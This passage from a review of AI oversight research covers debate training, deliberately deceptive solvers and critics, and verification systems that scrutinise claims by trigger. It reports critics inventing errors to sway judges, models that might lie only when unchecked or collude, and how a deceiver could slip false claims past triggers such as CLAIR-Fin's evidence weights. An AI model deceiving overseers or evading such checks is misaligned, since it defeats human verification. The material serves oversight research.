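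The two teams explain the trouble differently. The team that observed the harsh critiques blames the rules of its debate. The critic gained from every rejection, even of a correct solution. It had no incentive to be honest, and it always had the last word. Possible remedies include penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious and having both sides give their final statements at the same time. The researchers had results from only one random seed per set-up and presented them as an illustration.

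Kenton and colleagues point instead to the models and the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and recognise most wrong solutions before training. They think this is why the other team artificially weakened the model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder problems, so both the solver and the critic still had useful mathematics to learn.

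Neither explanation has been tested on its own, but the Google DeepMind results give some support to the first. The critic in those experiments also gained from every rejection and spoke last in the format with only a critique. It stopped conceding that solutions were correct, even when instructed to confirm them. Without a word limit, it too overwhelmed the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the critic's advantage of seeing the solution before deciding how to attack it.

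Critique length may also be part of the answer. The 768-token limit in the Qwen experiment, roughly 550 to 600 words, applied to each speech as well as to private reasoning. That left several times as much room for rhetoric as the Google DeepMind critic had, and much less for thinking. A direct test would train the same models with short and long critiques while keeping their private reasoning the same.

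### Deliberate deception

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of deception by telling the solver to give convincing wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver given normal instructions. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

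They also told both sides to mislead the weakened judge. Training again raised the solver's accuracy to a similar peak, but it did not make the critic honest. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it.

A model instructed to lie is a weak substitute for one that has its own reasons to deceive. A model with its own reasons could answer correctly whenever it expected to be checked and lie only when it did not, so it might look exactly like an honest model on mathematics problems with known answers. The two debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both are trying to win, and Kenton and colleagues rely on starting with models that are not already misaligned enough to collude.

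Another problem with scoring only the final answer is that a solution can reach the right number through false steps and still count as correct. A critic that finds a false step also hasn't shown that the final answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem again. Cross-examination would then save the judge much less work than expected, and the proofs that it saves work also assume an accurate judge. A document like the bridge report poses a different problem, because no single number shows whether the whole document is honest.

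Extra debate rounds may not help against a model that deliberately underperforms. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that when debaters were instructed to answer wrongly on some topics, training restored correct answers more slowly if the debates were longer.

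## Tests of systems that choose which claims to scrutinise

In the training experiments, every solution within a run got the same number of critiques and rebuttals. Other systems scrutinise some claims more than others, depending on a trigger. The trigger may be an alleged error, a severe objection, a disagreement or the resources a check requires. Claims that don't set it off are not closely inspected, which is a weakness if whoever makes them is trying to deceive.

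### Searching for errors, then confirming them

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* presents OSVerify, a system from Stanford University that filters AI-written mathematical solutions before human experts read them. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable, so OSVerify tries to reject as many invalid solutions as it can while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

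1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts and then splits each part again, unless a part is already too small to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, its two parts and their four subparts.
2. The model lists possible errors in each piece. It always sees the full solution as well, so it can find a flaw in the overall strategy or a slip in one line.
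3. The model examines each alleged error 16 separate times. Each time, it votes that the error is not real, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" votes for any one error reaches a threshold.

The model searches every passage for errors, but only an alleged error triggers the 16 votes. A solution passes immediately if the model alleges no errors in it.

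The main comparison was with a simpler method, in which the same model judged the whole solution 16 times. The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the verifier. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b when allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones.

| Benchmark | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
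|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions sent to experts by 46%. Training the validator, the model that votes on alleged errors, increased the average cut to 57%, but didn't help on Hard2Verify. If 5% of candidate solutions were valid, then at the FirstProof-Eval rates an expert would read about 14 solutions for every valid one with simple voting, and about nine with untrained OSVerify.

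The researchers chose the thresholds for these figures on the test solutions themselves, which makes both methods look better than they are. They also ran a stricter check on Putnam100, setting the thresholds with 100 valid solutions to other problems. With a 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones, while simple voting rejected no solutions.

Part of the argument for separating the search from the confirmation is that the model tells good from bad better when it has a specific error to judge, with its score rising from 0.68 to 0.90. But the model scored 0.68 when classifying 94 solutions that people had labelled valid or invalid, and 0.90 when classifying alleged errors that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had labelled serious or not. Some of the rise may therefore come from the change of material. The second score also does not measure how well the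 model finds errors. The rejection rates in the table are better evidence, because both methods had to classify the same solutions.

### Whether to spend more on finding or confirming

On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution. Of these, 28% went to splitting the solution, 23% to searching for errors, and 49% to confirming them. At roughly 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, the best settings of OSVerify rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions and simple voting rejected 41.4%, so OSVerify's advantage doesn't come from using more computation.

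The validator checks only alleged errors, so OSVerify can't catch an error that its search misses. But a wider search produces more false alarms. Suppose a valid solution attracts three false alarms, and the validator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one. OSVerify would then reject 5.9% of such solutions. If a wider search doubled the false alarms to six, it would reject 11.4%, and the validator would have to be stricter about confirming errors to bring that under a 5% limit.

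The benchmarks include an example of each bottleneck. On Hard2Verify, the validator confirmed nearly all the serious errors the search found, so only a better search could have helped much. On Putnam100, when the researchers allowed no false rejections, untrained OSVerify could not reject anything. Evidently, every vote upheld a false alarm about at least one valid solution. With the same search but a trained validator, OSVerify rejected 85.8% of invalid solutions.

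Most of the benefit of splitting came from the first two levels. The benefit of extra votes depended on how many false rejections the researchers allowed. When they allowed 10%, the benefit levelled off after relatively few votes. When they allowed none, going from 10 votes to 30 on FirstProof-Eval raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5%. Extra votes on whole solutions did not help. On Putnam100, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%.

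*VStress* (2026), which proposes a way to audit repeated AI checks, concludes that another verifier is useful only if it adds information that the earlier ones lacked. Once the votes have levelled off, a different kind of check is probably a better use of the budget.

The researchers also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after correction. In a paper on another conjecture, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that the search can find subtle errors, but that a confirmed error isn't always a reason to reject the conclusion. Neither these cases nor the benchmarks show how well OSVerify would handle deception. The invalid solutions in the benchmarks were mostly failed attempts by language models, and nobody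 had tried to hide the flaws.

### Severity as a trigger

*CLAIR-Fin*, the system that allows a rebuttal only after a high-severity attack and stops at two, first decides whether a claim goes to debate at all. Its developers weighted each kind of evidence according to the type of claim. For a claim about a number, a table counts for 0.55, a calculated figure for 0.30, prose for 0.10 and a chart for 0.05. The claim goes to debate if the weights of the evidence found for it total less than 0.75. A number supported only by a table (0.55) is therefore debated, while one supported by a table and a calculation (0.85) is not.

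The developers tested the system on 500 questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank, and it sent nearly two thirds of the claims to debate. When they removed the debate stage, the share of fully correct answers fell from 59.2% to 52.4%. Faithfulness, a language model's rating of how well the evidence supports the answers, fell from 0.889 to 0.770.

That comparison shows the value of having some debate, but not the value of rationing it by severity. The developers acknowledge that they did not test a fixed number of rounds, measure the cost of the extra model calls or try adversarial questions. A simpler system with a different search technique and no debate scored 0.874 for faithfulness, so better evidence retrieval might provide much of the same benefit.

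Other work gives some reason to doubt that adaptive debate would beat a short debate of fixed length. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that exchange and revise answers, with no dishonest side. A short fixed cutoff had the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Rules that stopped the exchange based on the agents' answers helped on some tasks but used more tokens.

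In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), AI agents debated how to turn practical planning problems into mathematical ones. The first round raised accuracy on one benchmark from 54.1% to 79.3%. Later rounds raised accuracy on a harder benchmark from 71.0% to 74.0%, but could lower it on simpler ones. An ideal rule would give extra rounds only to the hard problems, but the gains from later rounds are so small that the rule would have to be accurate and use little compute to be worth having.

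### Cost as a trigger

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, study a budget shared among many candidate answers. Each answer must pass several checks, which use different amounts of the budget. The scores are noisy, so the overseer may need to repeat checks. The system accepts an answer only when there is enough statistical confidence that its average score on each check is above a set threshold. The aim is to accept as many good answers as the budget allows while keeping the chance of accepting any bad one below a fixed level.

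The cost of establishing that an answer passes one check is roughly proportional to

2*c* / Δ²,

where *c* is the price of running the check once and Δ is the margin by which the answer's average score clears the threshold. A check with a price of 1 and a margin of 0.1 comes to 200, and so does a check with a price of 25 and a margin of 0.5. The system estimates the total for each answer and works first on the answers with the lowest totals. The extra scrutiny therefore goes to the answers that look easiest to approve, and the system leaves the rest undecided when the money runs out.

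Xue and colleagues compared this cost-aware method with uniform allocation and with an adaptive method that ignores prices. All three used the same standard for accepting an answer. In simulations with 12 candidate answers, six of them good, and checks priced at 1, 2, 4 and 25, the cost-aware method accepted more good answers than either alternative over a wide range of budgets.

Xue and colleagues then used 100 school-level mathematics questions, with answers from the model Qwen3-8B. The check that used the least compute looked for a readable final answer. The next had the same model solve the question again and compared the results, and the one that used the most compute took a majority over five new attempts. Uniform allocation accepted almost no answers on small budgets. At the largest budget, the cost-aware method accepted more correct answers than any other method. They report the sizes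 of these differences only in graphs.

They also prove that, as the permitted chance of error approaches zero, no equally reliable method can accept more good answers, to a first approximation. This result holds in the limit, and practical budgets may be much larger. In the main simulations, with a permitted error of 2%, the budgets were 16 to 35 times what the limiting formula gives for accepting all six good answers.

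Some bad answers in the simulations were decoys, which passed every check except the last and most expensive one. The method that ignored prices spent more of its budget on expensive checks of these decoys, and the difference grew as the price of the last check rose from 4 to 40. The decoys could waste some of the budget but could not gain acceptance, because an answer has to pass every check. That requirement helps protect against deception, provided the checks are accurate. In the mathematics test, the same model wrote and checked the answers, so an error it made consistently could pass all three checks.

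### Disagreement as a trigger

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to decide where human experts should spend their time. The experts were PhD students checking claims in AI-written research reports on their own specialities. Because a report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult one can take hours to check, the researchers selected about 40 per report, favouring those that were central to its argument and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful.

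The experts first judged the claims without help, and then an AI challenger judged the same claims. When the challenger disagreed with the current verdict, the expert compared the reasons on both sides and kept or changed the verdict. The researchers repeated this with two more challengers, each stronger than the last. To measure accuracy, they had hidden 143 test claims with known answers among the others.

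| Stage | Challenger | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits took about a third of the experts' time and removed about three quarters of their errors on the hidden claims. However, the challenger changed in every round, so the improvement could have come from more rounds, better challengers or both. There was also no comparison group of experts who looked again without a challenger. In the two-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues, some judges improved on a second look whether or not they had seen counter-arguments.

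Unlike the other three studies, this one included deliberately misleading claims. The researchers made 120 of the hidden claims false by altering real sentences. For example, they changed a figure of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300, and swapped the findings of two studies. Since 84% of the hidden claims were false, an expert who rejected all of them would have scored 84%. The final 90.9% is therefore weak evidence of how often experts would reject true claims. The altered claims also went straight into the experts' batches, so the study did not test whether the selection rule would have picked them.

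A disagreement trigger misses any error that both sides share. In one breakdown of the verdicts, the expert and the AI were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the expert corrected none of these. The AI led the expert to the right verdict on 22.4% of the claims and to the wrong one on 2.8%.

### False claims that look ordinary

If a system scrutinises suspicious-looking claims, a deceiver can make false claims look ordinary. If disagreement between the expert and the challenger triggers scrutiny, the deceiver could repeat a misconception that both are likely to hold. Deceiving OSVerify is harder because the flaw would have to escape notice in the whole solution and in every smaller piece that contains it.

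*CLAIR-Fin* has a more obvious gap. For a claim about causes, one relevant passage of prose has a weight of 0.75, exactly enough for the claim to skip debate. Its developers acknowledge that exaggerated causal claims are therefore the least likely to be attacked. A final check still compares the claim with the evidence, but a deceiver who knew the rule could present a doubtful claim as causal and attach a plausible passage.

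A trigger can fail in this way while appearing to work well. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) studies rules that use warning signs to decide which outputs to check, and scores them mainly by hit rate, the share of checks that find an error. A rule that catches plenty of careless mistakes will have a high hit rate even if every planted lie goes unchecked. The study also reports other measures because hit rate can favour rules that check too little.

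One reply is to reserve part of the budget for checking claims chosen at random. A deceiver cannot avoid these checks by changing how a claim looks. Suppose both false claims in the bridge report look ordinary. An engineer who checks only the five most suspicious claims will catch neither. Checking five claims at random would catch at least one of them 24% of the time, and checking the three most suspicious claims plus two others at random would do so 11% of the time.

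Random checks therefore set a minimum chance of detection, but, as in the model of Bańka and Chudziak, that chance is low for any single report. Over ten such reports from the same AI system, however, the engineer would have a 68% chance of catching at least one lie. Random checks also measure what the trigger misses. If the engineer checked 100 randomly chosen claims that the trigger had passed over and found them all true, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the claims it passed over were false.

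The random draws could be weighted towards claims where a liar would gain the most, as in the inspection games, or towards those the conclusion depends on most, as in the proofs about obfuscated arguments. Neither method requires a claim to look suspicious.

None of the four studies tested random checks against an author who adapts to the trigger. The closest test was a replay by Huang and colleagues, in which the expert's decisions counted for only a random share of the disputes in each round. With decisions on a quarter of the disputes, final accuracy was 76.2%, which achieved about half of the improvement from auditing them all. With decisions on three quarters, it was 89.5%, almost as high as with a full audit. The replay shows how to save expert time on disputed claims, but it never sampled claims on which everyone agreed.

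The method of Xue and colleagues also reserves a little of its budget for returning regularly to the least-used combination of answer and check, so that unlucky early scores don't mislead it. In their simulations, this rule could account for at most 148 of the first 10,000 checks. They did not test it against deception. A direct test would be to train a model to get false claims past a known trigger for scrutiny, then compare detection rates with and without reserving some checks for randomly chosen claims, at the same total budget.
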